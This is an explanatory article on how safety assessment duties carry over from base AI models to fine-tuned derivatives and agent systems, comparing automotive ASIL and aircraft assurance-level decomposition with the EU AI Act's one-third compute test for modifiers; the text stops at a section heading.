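# How assessment obligations pass from base AI models to fine-tuned derivatives and agent systems

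## Base models, derivatives, agent systems and assessment tiers

A base model is an AI model that a later developer builds on. A base language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer adjusted by training on a large amount of text. Other developers can train these weights further, compress them, or average them with the weights of related models. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative. Developers can also connect one or more models to software that lets them search the web, edit files or place orders. The models and this software, including its tools and permissions, form an agent system.

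Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require the makers of some models to assess them. If one company trains a model, a second alters it and a third builds a product on the result, someone has to decide how deeply to assess the original model, the altered model and the product, who does each assessment, and which earlier results still apply.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another actor developed. The paper cites over 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Reusing earlier assessment results matters because a full assessment of every modified model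 would be expensive.

### An example with three companies

In a hypothetical case, one company, the base developer, trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It releases the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter the weights. A second company, the fine-tuner, trains the model further on 2 billion tokens of medical text. A third, the agent builder, connects the medical model to an ordering system and sells an agent that orders medicines.

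Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took. For large language models of the ordinary dense type, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Applied to the example, the formula gives these figures:

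| Company | Contribution | Weights | Training compute | New permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | 70-billion-parameter model | created | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | none |
| Fine-tuner | 2 billion tokens of medical text | altered | 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | none |
| Agent builder | software, tools, access to ordering | unchanged | none | can order medicines |

The fine-tuner's share is one part in 7,500 of the original run.

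These figures are realistic. Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, includes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) puts that run at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) turned the same model into a medical one with about 534,000 questions and answers. Their run used 64 processors for three hours and six minutes, or 199 GPU-hours, about a thirty-thousandth of the original. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, training on the invented fine-tuner's 2 billion tokens would take roughly 750 GPU-hours, or half a day on 64 processors.

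### From base model to product

Pretraining, the first long training run, produces a model that predicts the next token. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the usual stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Preference alignment uses pairs of better and worse answers. The base developer often completes all these stages before release, and the released model still counts as a base model for whoever builds on it.

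Each training stage changes the weights and can change behaviour it was not meant to affect. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on short texts, the models' ability to find information in long documents collapsed, and restoring it took an additional stage with long texts. The division of compute between stages also varies. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,200 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the reinforcement learning run that produced its released model, whereas *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 327 for all other stages combined.

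**Fine-tuning** by a later company uses the same methods, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs a lot of memory, because the hardware has to hold several extra numbers for each weight during training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) estimates 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. At the same ratio, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1.1 terabytes.

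Low-rank adapters (LoRA) avoid most of this. The developer freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix W holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so together they hold about 262,000, or 1/256 as many. Memory needs fall nearly eightfold, according to *LoRAFusion* (2025).

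Adapters save little computation, though, because every training token still has to pass through all the frozen weights. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) counts four operations per frozen parameter for each token, compared with six for full fine-tuning. In its test on a small model, adapters also needed more training steps, and used 85 to 95% of the compute of full fine-tuning (with one run per setting, so the figures are approximate). Adapters therefore make fine-tuning possible on modest hardware without much reducing the FLOP that a regulator would count. They also tend to change a model's behaviour less. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which adapter-tuned models stayed closer to what they had learned in pretraining, while fully fine-tuned models fitted the new data more closely.

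The changes caused by fine-tuning can matter to the next company that builds on the model. In the MeditronFO experiment, which used full fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model's score on a test of medical exam questions rose from 61.9% to 71.1%, but its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 63.4% to 42.9%. Training on answers written by a different model reduced that loss by about a third, so some of it came from the style of the training answers. An agent builder who chose the medical version for its medical scores would get a model much worse at following instructions, and would learn this only if somebody had run the second test.

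**Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It changes nearly every weight slightly but is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Quantising the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* took only 8 GPU-hours. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) added a short round of repair training on about 100 million tokens, after which their quantised chat models kept between 90 and 104% of the originals' benchmark accuracy. At the lower end of that range, the quantised model has lost a tenth of its measured ability, though most users would regard it as the same model.

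**Merging** combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. It needs no training or data, only enough memory to hold the files. Panferov and colleagues averaged successive snapshots of a single training run. Hobbyists and companies also merge derivatives that different people made from one base, producing weights that none of the earlier tests covered.

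**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so it is a separate case from a derivative, although it may pick up much of the teacher's behaviour. Panferov and colleagues distilled three students of up to 4 billion parameters from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, using less than 12% of the compute used to pretrain the teacher. A model can also get its weights from one model and learn from the outputs of another. The MeditronFO team's medical model has its weights from Apertus, but the team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write its training answers, so its manner of answering comes partly from gpt-oss.

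**Scaffolding** is the software around a model: the standing instructions, tools, memory, and a control loop that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. It doesn't change the model's weights. Its largest effect is on what the model is permitted to do. The same medical model can describe a dose in a chat window or send an order to a supplier, depending on what the agent builder has connected.

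A model's behaviour can also change without retraining, sometimes by as much as retraining would change it. The Apertus 1.5 models have a "thinking" mode that users switch on through the format of the request, without changing the weights. It raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Williams and colleagues report an earlier analysis by Tom Davidson and others of techniques such as tool use, prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. Most of these techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Scaffolding alone uses no training compute, so it does not affect a measure based on training compute.

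### What an assessment obligation contains

An assessment obligation is a duty to find out what a model or system can do and how it might cause harm, and to leave a record that others can check. It usually involves some combination of testing, documentation, outside review and incident reporting. Testing includes standard benchmarks and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Documentation records how the developer built the model, what it is for and what the tests found. In an outside review, someone independent examines the tests or the record. Incident reporting continues after release and requires the developer to tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong. A tier is the grade that determines how much of this a model or system needs.

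The AI Act is the most developed example, and three of its terms recur in discussions of the subject. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many products. The Commission's rough test is whether the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or one that the Commission has designated as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant,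 and the Commission's indicator of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

The tiers differ considerably in depth. According to the European Commission's summary, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft. Outside review is the least settled element, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field of external evaluators "is still developing" and that their methods may at first be inconsistent.

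At 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the example's base model is a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold. If its licence is genuinely free and open-source and the developer makes no money from the model, most of the lower tier's obligations don't apply, and the developer needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The AI Act's rules for models would then require no safety testing of the base model, so a company that later builds on it may have very little earlier assessment to rely on.

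The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a separate set of four risk levels for AI systems, from minimal to unacceptable. The second highest, "high risk", includes AI-based safety components of products, and the page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Whether an agent that orders medicines is high risk depends on its purpose and on whether it counts as part of a medical device. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 amending law postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, but kept the original dates for the rules on general-purpose models.

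### Three candidate rules

There are three obvious candidates for an authority or a cautious customer who wants one principle for setting the tier of everything made from a base model.

The simplest approach is inheritance, in which a derivative and anything built on it take the tier of the base model. In the example, the medical model and the ordering agent would both stay in the lower tier for general-purpose models, because the base model is in that tier.

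Under fresh grading, each product receives a tier based on its own abilities and use, regardless of its base model's tier. The fine-tuner would have its model graded as a source of medical answers, and the agent builder would have its agent graded as a system that orders medicines.

An assessor first grades the harm the finished system could do, then divides the resulting requirements among its parts according to how they fit together. Car and aircraft engineers similarly use integrity levels, which are grades that determine how rigorously they must develop and check each component. The agent system's grade would be based on the harm of a patient receiving the wrong medicine. The medical model's share of the requirements would depend on the safeguards between it and the supplier, such as a separate program that blocks abnormal doses or a pharmacist who approves every order.

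## How car and aircraft standards allocate integrity levels to components

Car and aircraft engineers start from the harm the whole vehicle could do when they set integrity levels. They assign a level to the function that could cause that harm, then pass the level down to the parts that carry out the function. Under strict conditions, they may give a part a lower level if a second, independent part guards against the same harm.

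### How a hazard in a car gets its level

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Hazards too slight for ASIL A fall under "quality management" (QM), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. The rules for dividing up integrity levels are in Part 9, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO marked for revision in July 2024.

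The rating begins with a list of hazards. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues at the US Department of Transportation, identifies four hazards for a generic electric power steering system. One is unintended lateral motion, in which the car moves sideways further or faster than the driver or another vehicle system commanded, or in the opposite direction.

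Analysts then rate each hazard on three scales, in a range of driving situations. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in the situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. A zero on any scale means that the hazard needs no ASIL. For the worst severity, S3, the other combinations give these levels:

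| Exposure | C1 (easy to control) | C2 | C3 (hard to control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very rare) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 (common) | B | C | D |

Each entry drops by one level for S2 and by two for S1. Adding the three class numbers gives the same result: a sum of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

Suppose a car's steering turns by itself on a motorway. The crash could kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and many drivers could not correct the car in time (C3), so the hazard rates D. In a car park, the same fault might rate only S1, E3 and C2, which gives QM. The steering system has to meet the stricter of the two ratings.

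A higher level means more work. According to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, the standard's calculations of hardware failure probability apply only at levels B, C and D. At D, the standard also highly recommends laborious software testing to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

### From safety goal to component

For each hazard, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall not move sideways without a command". They break the goal into more detailed requirements and allocate those to hardware and software components. The ASIL passes from the hazard to the goal, then to the requirements and the components, as Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes.

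The level therefore depends on what a part does in a particular vehicle. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* uses climate control as an example. Keeping the cabin comfortable rates only QM, but the same hardware also demists the windscreen, and a driver who cannot see the road is in danger. According to *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011), a part can satisfy requirements up to a given ASIL in a given system, and it is a common misconception that a supplier can sell "an ASIL D chip" that is good for any car.

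A component that serves several functions takes the highest ASIL among them by default. If one microcontroller runs both the power steering (D) and the seat heating (QM), all the software on it must meet ASIL D, because a bug in the seat-heating code could overwrite memory that the steering code is using.

Engineers can avoid this default by demonstrating freedom from interference, which the standard defines as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement (quoted in Haworth, 2017, *A question about ISO26262*). A failure cascades when it makes another element fail. In the microcontroller, the engineers might block the seat-heating code from accessing the steering code's memory, limit its processor time and check every message it sends. Producing the evidence can take a lot of effort, because analysts have to check whether the failure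 of each part of the lower-level channel could spread (Analog Devices, *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities*).

Freedom from interference is a weaker property than independence. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* points out that it covers only cascading failures, not common-cause failures, in which one event disables two elements at once. If a power cut stops both the seat heater and the steering assistance, the seat heater has not interfered with the steering. Freedom from interference is enough for parts that merely share a chip, because the seat heater isn't needed to keep the steering safe. Two parts that are meant to back each other up need full independence.

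### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Decomposition replaces one requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would achieve the safety goal by itself, and allocates them to independent components. ISO 26262 permits the following combinations:

| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
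| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal. A team with a B(D) requirement develops its part using ASIL B methods, and anyone who later handles the part can see from the (D) that it supports half of an ASIL D safety argument.

Integration, when engineers put the two parts together and test the combination, stays at the bracketed level, according to a commenter on FS-Micro's *Article #56* who cites the text of the standard. Confirmation reviews, in which people independent of the developers check the main safety documents, also stay at that level, as do the numerical targets for random hardware failures. On FS-Micro's reading, a QM(D) microcontroller has no special requirements against design errors but must still meet the ASIL D targets for hardware faults.

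The result of one split can be split again. For example, the documentation of No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists B(D) + A(D) as a valid split of C(D). The letter in brackets stays D however many times this happens.

Favaro and Piovesan use an industrial case to show how an allocation develops. A control function reads several sensors and switches on an electric motor, and doing so at the wrong moment is an ASIL D hazard. Each sensor measures something different, and a false reading from any one of them could cause the hazard, so the sensors, the processor, the software, the driver circuit that powers the motor, and the motor all start at D.

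The driver circuit, its command line and the motor are the first components to drop to QM, and they do so without decomposition. The motor is a brushless three-phase type, which turns only if it receives precisely timed signals, and a broken driver circuit could not produce those by accident. If the motor ran on a steady current, all three components would have stayed at D.

The hazard analysis then shows that the motor is dangerous only above a certain road speed. The engineers add a speed sensor and a check that stops the motor from activating above that speed, so two things now have to go wrong before anyone is in danger. This makes the car safer but does not change any ASIL, because the engineers have not yet shown that the check is independent of the function it guards.

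They first try to run the check as separate software on the same processor, but the two programs share an operating system, memory and arithmetic unit, so demonstrating their independence is too difficult. They then move the check to a small programmable chip that has its own clock and power supply and can cut off the motor's driver circuit. It costs about a tenth as much as a full microcontroller. The chip is rated D(D), and the large main processor, with its complicated software, drops to QM(D).

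The other two combinations were possible in principle. B(D) + B(D) would have required two full processors with differently written software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. Assigning C(D) to the processor and A(D) to the safety chip reverses the usual practice of giving the simpler part the higher level, but it can be the right choice when a project has to reuse an older chip that is too simple for anything above A.

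### Looking for what two parts share

The evidence for independence comes from a dependent failure analysis. Analysts look for any way that a failure in one part could cause the other to fail, or that a single cause could make both fail. They consider shared hardware and power, shared inputs, the physical environment, and common origins such as the same specification, design or software tool. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that if the parts are not sufficiently independent, both redundant requirements return to the original ASIL.

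In the power steering system that Becker and colleagues describe, for example, a sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, a control module calculates how much help to give, and an electric motor supplies it. A manufacturer could split the ASIL D goal of preventing unintended lateral motion into two B(D) requirements. The first is that the control module must never command a force that nobody asked for. The second is that a separate monitoring chip must compare the motor's force with the driver's effort and cut the motor's power if the two don't match. Meeting either requirement would prevent the hazard.

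A dependent failure analysis of this design might turn up four problems:

| Shared cause or chain | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts read the same torque sensor | The sensor reports a left turn as a right turn; the module steers the wrong way and the monitor sees no conflict | A second sensor for the monitor |
| One power supply feeds both | A voltage dip corrupts both calculations at once | Separate supplies, or a voltage check that shuts the motor off |
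| The module can block the line that carries the shut-off signal | The module fails and takes the monitor's only means of acting with it | A dedicated line |
| Both teams worked from one specification | A mistake in it appears in both programs | Independent review of the specification |

The reversed sensor comes from Becker and colleagues' hazard analysis. The last row is the easiest to overlook, because two parts can sit in separate boxes with separate wiring and still contain the same mistake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent failure analysis for safety critical IP and SoCs* explains that a measure against a shared cause must meet the ASIL of the initial requirement, which here is D. The voltage check would therefore need ASIL D development, even though the two parts it protects need only B.

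The design also depends on a safe state, a condition that both parts can fall back to. With electric power steering, cutting the motor leaves the driver with heavy but working mechanical steering, although Becker and colleagues list the sudden loss of assistance as a hazard in itself. A full steer-by-wire car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so a monitor that only cut the power would stop the unintended steering but leave the driver unable to steer. The car therefore needs a second working steering path, and the manufacturer has to redo the allocation from the start.

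### Aircraft functions and items

Civil aircraft developers follow two documents from the standards body SAE International. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment. SAE published the current revisions, ARP4754B and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), in December 2023. Both are recommended practice, and a manufacturer may satisfy the authorities by equivalent means.

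Aircraft levels run from A, the strictest, to E, the least strict, the reverse of the order for cars. The level depends on the failure condition, which is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 circular *AC 25.1309-1B* defines the classes of failure condition. A catastrophic condition would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and calls for level A. A hazardous condition (B) would seriously or fatally injure a few occupants or greatly reduce safety margins. A major condition (C) would significantly reduce those margins or add to the crew's workload, a minor condition (D) would do so slightly, and a condition in the last class (E) would have no effect on safety.

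Aircraft developers assign levels to both functions and items. A function, such as "control engine thrust", gets a function development assurance level (FDAL). An item, meaning a piece of software or electronic hardware, gets an item development assurance level (IDAL). Zhu and Wang describe how this works for a jet engine's control system in *Application of Development Assurance Methodologies to Electronic Engine Control System (EECS)*. The whole system is at FDAL A, and each complex subsystem takes the FDAL of its own functions. Sensors, cables and other simple parts don't go through the full assurance process if engineers can test and analyse them completely.

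Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis and implementation recommendations for ARP4754B and ARP4754A*, count 29 objectives in ARP4754B for each of levels A, B and C, 11 for D and 3 for E. The previous revision had 34, 34, 33, 11 and 2. Since a level B function has as many objectives to meet as a level A function, most of the reduction in work at a lower level has to come from the separate standards for software and hardware, or from meeting the same objectives less stringently.

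### Functional failure sets and the two options

To see whether a part can take a lower level, the developers ask which errors could together produce the failure condition. A functional failure set is a function or item, or a specific group of them, whose misbehaviour leads to that condition. The members of a set can belong to different systems. Suppose that a thrust reverser opening in flight would be catastrophic, and that it can open only if the command function sends a false signal and the locking function also releases the lock. Those two functions form a functional failure set. If a single error in one computer could cause both, that computer would be a set with one member.

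Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, presented the assignment rules to an FAA conference on behalf of the committee that was drafting ARP4754A:

| Failure condition | One member, or members not independent | Option 1 | Option 2 | Floor for further members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | one member at A | two members at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | one member at B | two members at C | D |
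| Major | C | one member at C | two members at D | none |
| Minor | D | one member at D | each by its own effects | none |
| No safety effect | E | E | E | none |

For the thrust reverser, option 1 would put one function, such as the lock, at level A. The command function would then take the level required by its own worst individual effect, but never lower than C. If a false command with the lock still closed were only a minor problem, that effect would require only D, so the command function would be at C. Option 2 would put both functions at B. Under either option, the work of integrating the two stays at level A.

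The table describes a draft from 2008. Qian and colleagues report that ARP4754B keeps the general principles and extends them to level E, while the detailed assignment procedure has moved to Appendix P of ARP4761A. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* calls the new version an alignment release, with larger changes left to a future Revision C. A developer who assigns levels today has to work from Appendix P rather than the 2008 table.

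The aircraft rules are stricter than the car rules in two ways. A car maker may pair an ASIL D part with a QM part, which needs no special safety development, whereas the partner of a level A member in a catastrophic failure set must be at least level C. A car maker may also split a requirement repeatedly, but under the aircraft rules every further split must stay in the table row of the original failure condition. A catastrophic function must therefore include one member at level A or two at level B, however many times developers divide it.

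### Two kinds of independence

Aircraft developers have to consider two kinds of independence separately, because they protect against different mistakes. Functional independence means the members have different functions and requirements, which makes it unlikely that one wrong or misunderstood requirement will cause errors in both. Item development independence means the hardware or software designs differ, which protects against a shared coding error or an error caused by a shared programming language or design tool. Physical separation and separate checking teams are useful for other reasons, but they don't count towards a lower level.

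Neither kind implies the other. Two quite different functions may run on identical computers with the same operating system, and a fault in that system would defeat both. Two teams may also write different programs for different computers from one specification, and an error in the specification would then reach both. Beland's four cases for a catastrophic condition are as follows:

| Independence shown | Function levels (FDAL) | Item levels (IDAL) |
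|---|---|---|
| Neither | A | A |
| Functional only | option 1 or 2 | A for the shared items |
| Item development only | A | option 1 or 2 |
| Both | option 1 or 2 | option 1 or 2, same row |

In the last case, the developers also have to check how function and item levels combine. One function may be at level A but run on a level C item, while the other is at level C and runs on a level A item. The function levels and the item levels each look acceptable on their own, but neither path has level A treatment throughout.

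### Why the levels are not probabilities

Many engineers explain decomposition by multiplying failure probabilities, which wrongly treats development errors as if they were random hardware failures. They reason that two parts that each fail rarely will almost never fail together, so two ASIL B parts are as good as one ASIL D part. An anonymous online notebook, also called *ASIL Decomposition*, derives the permitted pairs this way.

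Even for random failures, the joint failure rate of two parts is easy to miscalculate. The Japanese safety blogger sakurai (2020), in *Article #303*, notes that people often square the failure rate, which gives a result in "per hour squared", a meaningless unit. The joint rate is roughly the product of the two rates and the lifetime. If each part fails once in a million hours and the car runs for 10,000 hours, each has a 1% chance of failing over that lifetime. The chance that both fail is 0.01%, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. This assumes that nobody repairs the first failure and that the two failures share no cause. If 1% of each part's failures came from a shared cause, that would add 10⁻⁸ per hour and double the total.

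Development errors have no comparable rate. If a programmer has confused left and right for a certain input, the program will be wrong every time that input occurs. If two redundant programs contain the same mistake, they will both be wrong at the same moment, and multiplying two small probabilities does not show how likely that is. The integrity level determines how hard developers look for such mistakes. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped write ISO 26262, confirm in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that the standard's authors never intended decomposition to reduce the ASIL for random hardware failures. Part of the confusion may come from the older industrial standard IEC 61508, whose similar-looking rules for redundant hardware do concern random failures.

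The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran into the same difficulty when it proposed making the level of confidence in the development process a "safety objective" alongside the numerical ones. Its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records the objections. Boeing warned that readers might infer a link between the probability of a failure and the assurance level. Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective. An individual respondent, Syiad Al-Duri, added that an error copied into several identical systems could cause a catastrophe without any of them failing. EASA withdrew the text as too controversial, but maintained that for development errors a target such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence such as A. In its view, the two scales therefore correspond even though neither can be calculated from the other.

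### Misuse of decomposition

Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, argue that the term "ASIL decomposition" is misleading and that "requirements decomposition" would be better. In passages reproduced by Sakurai (2020) in *Article #299*, they describe engineers who start by asking how to build an ASIL D system out of ASIL B parts. These engineers then aim for lower levels and combine components without asking whether the architecture makes them independent. The correct order is to find two requirements that each achieve the goal, show that independent parts can carry them out, and only then read the levels from the table.

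One example of a faulty split concerns a car that steers with all four wheels. The original ASIL D requirement is that a failure of the wheel actuators must not leave the car without directional control. The faulty version gives the front wheels a C(D) requirement to steer as commanded and the rear wheels an A(D) requirement to do the same. C plus A is a permitted pair, but if the front wheels jam at full left, the rear wheels can't keep the car on the road. The second requirement therefore doesn't achieve the safety goal by itself, and the split provides no backup. Both pairs of wheels also receive commands from the same control unit.

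D'Ambrosio and Debouk reached a similar view a year later, and their explanation makes the misuse seem less careless. A car maker has to divide a system among suppliers and tell each one which level to meet. Designers also often build up from parts that already have an ASIL. Both practices encourage people to treat the levels as quantities they can add up before anyone has looked at the whole architecture.

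While the aircraft committee's rules were still in draft, a group of certification authorities raised the same objection. They feared that developers would apply the table twice, splitting one A into two Bs and then into four Cs. Beland replied that the text already ruled this out by keeping every split in its original row. Beland added that two level B members "don't easily make a Level A function", because the function as a whole still needs level A development and integration. The committee also denied that it was endorsing n-version programming, the practice of having several teams write the same program and comparing the outputs.

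The combinations that each industry permits are best understood as agreed engineering judgement. Neither industry derived them from measurements of how often separately developed parts contain the same error. In *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* (2009), published two years before the first edition of ISO 26262, Ward, Jesty and Rivett complained that standards had so far presented such schemes "without any justification", and proposed a more rigorous one. Beland described the aircraft table as the product of a "delicate consensus". In each case, a combination is only as good as the evidence that its parts are independent.

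## Finding the responsible provider after a modification under the EU AI Act

A car maker is responsible for the whole car and assigns integrity levels to its suppliers, but an open-weight AI model can pass through several companies with none in that role. The first step under the EU AI Act is therefore to determine who is the provider of which model. The Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider.

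The European Commission gave its answer in the July 2025 guidelines, in section 3.2 and an annex on counting compute. (Section numbers are the safer way to cite them. Some of the internal paragraph references are wrong: the one for the definition of training compute leads to a paragraph about enforcement dates.) The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a procedure, they come down to four questions:

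1. Is the modifier a different actor from the original provider, and not working on its behalf?
2. Did the modification significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk?
3. As an indicator of that, did the modification use more than a third of the original model's training compute?
4. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, which substitute applies?

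### Whether the modifier is a separate actor

The first question matters because of the lifecycle rule in section 2.2. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, regardless of how much compute it takes or whether the model is already on the market.

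If the base developer in the example trained its own model on another 5 trillion tokens of medical text, it would still have one model and would have to update its documentation. It would also have to add the new training compute to the model's total. Training on 8.8 trillion additional tokens instead of 5 trillion would raise that total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross it.

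A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains its own copy is clearly a separate actor from the original provider. It is harder to say who modified the model when a customer fine-tunes it through an API, because the customer uploads data but the original provider usually does the training, keeps the new weights and runs the model. The Commission says in a footnote to section 3.2 that control over the weights may be an important factor and that each case needs its own assessment. A customer who never holds the weights therefore has a good argument that the original provider made the modification. The lifecycle rule would then make the customer's version part of the provider's model, along with the versions of thousands of other customers. The Commission has not stated that consequence explicitly.

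A company can also become a model's provider without modifying it. Section 3.1.3 covers a developer that first releases its model outside the EU and clearly rules out its distribution and use in the EU. If the agent builder integrated such a model into an agent and sold the agent in the EU anyway, the agent builder would be the model's provider.

### More than a third of the original compute

The idea of a "significant change" comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, a product overhauled to alter its original performance, purpose or type may count as a new product. Changes in a model's generality are hard to measure, so the Commission uses compute as a proxy. It expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly.

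The Commission has described this indicator's status in two slightly different ways. In its guidelines, it calls the indicator "indicative", so a modification below one third could also count if it changed the model enough. In its published questions and answers, it tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third. A company far below one third can probably rely on the questions and answers in its dealings with the Commission, though a court would not have to follow them.

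According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the compute threshold may work for some fine-tuning but miss other modifications that use little compute yet substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. Even small fine-tunes can weaken a model's safeguards, as the next section describes.

### The example in numbers

The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of the base model's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The medical fine-tune used 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/2,500 of the threshold, so the fine-tuner does not become a provider.

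| Quantity | FLOP | Training tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The medical fine-tune | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 2 billion |
| Threshold in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10²¹ | 7 billion |
| Fallback when the base's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| One third of the base's compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |

When the modifier trains all the model's weights, the parameter count P in C ≈ 6 × P × D cancels out, so the test compares only token counts. The fine-tuner would need more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. Each pass over the same data counts, so three passes over the 2 billion medical tokens would total 6 billion, less than 1/800 of that threshold. Training with adapters takes about four operations per parameter and token instead of six, which would raise the threshold to 7.5 trillion tokens.

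A company that kept no record of its token count can use its hardware logs instead. The annex's second formula multiplies the number of processors by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the percentage of that speed they reached. The real medical version of Apertus took 199 GPU-hours. If those were H100-class processors running at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its calculations, the run used about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the threshold for Apertus.

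The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. This margin makes no difference for a modification that used 1/2,500 of the original model's compute, but it would matter near the one-third threshold. A modifier that reports 30% of the original compute might have used 39%, which is over the threshold.

The agent builder used no training compute, so it cannot become the provider of a model under this test. It may be the provider of an AI system, and system providers have separate duties.

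### When nobody knows the original figure

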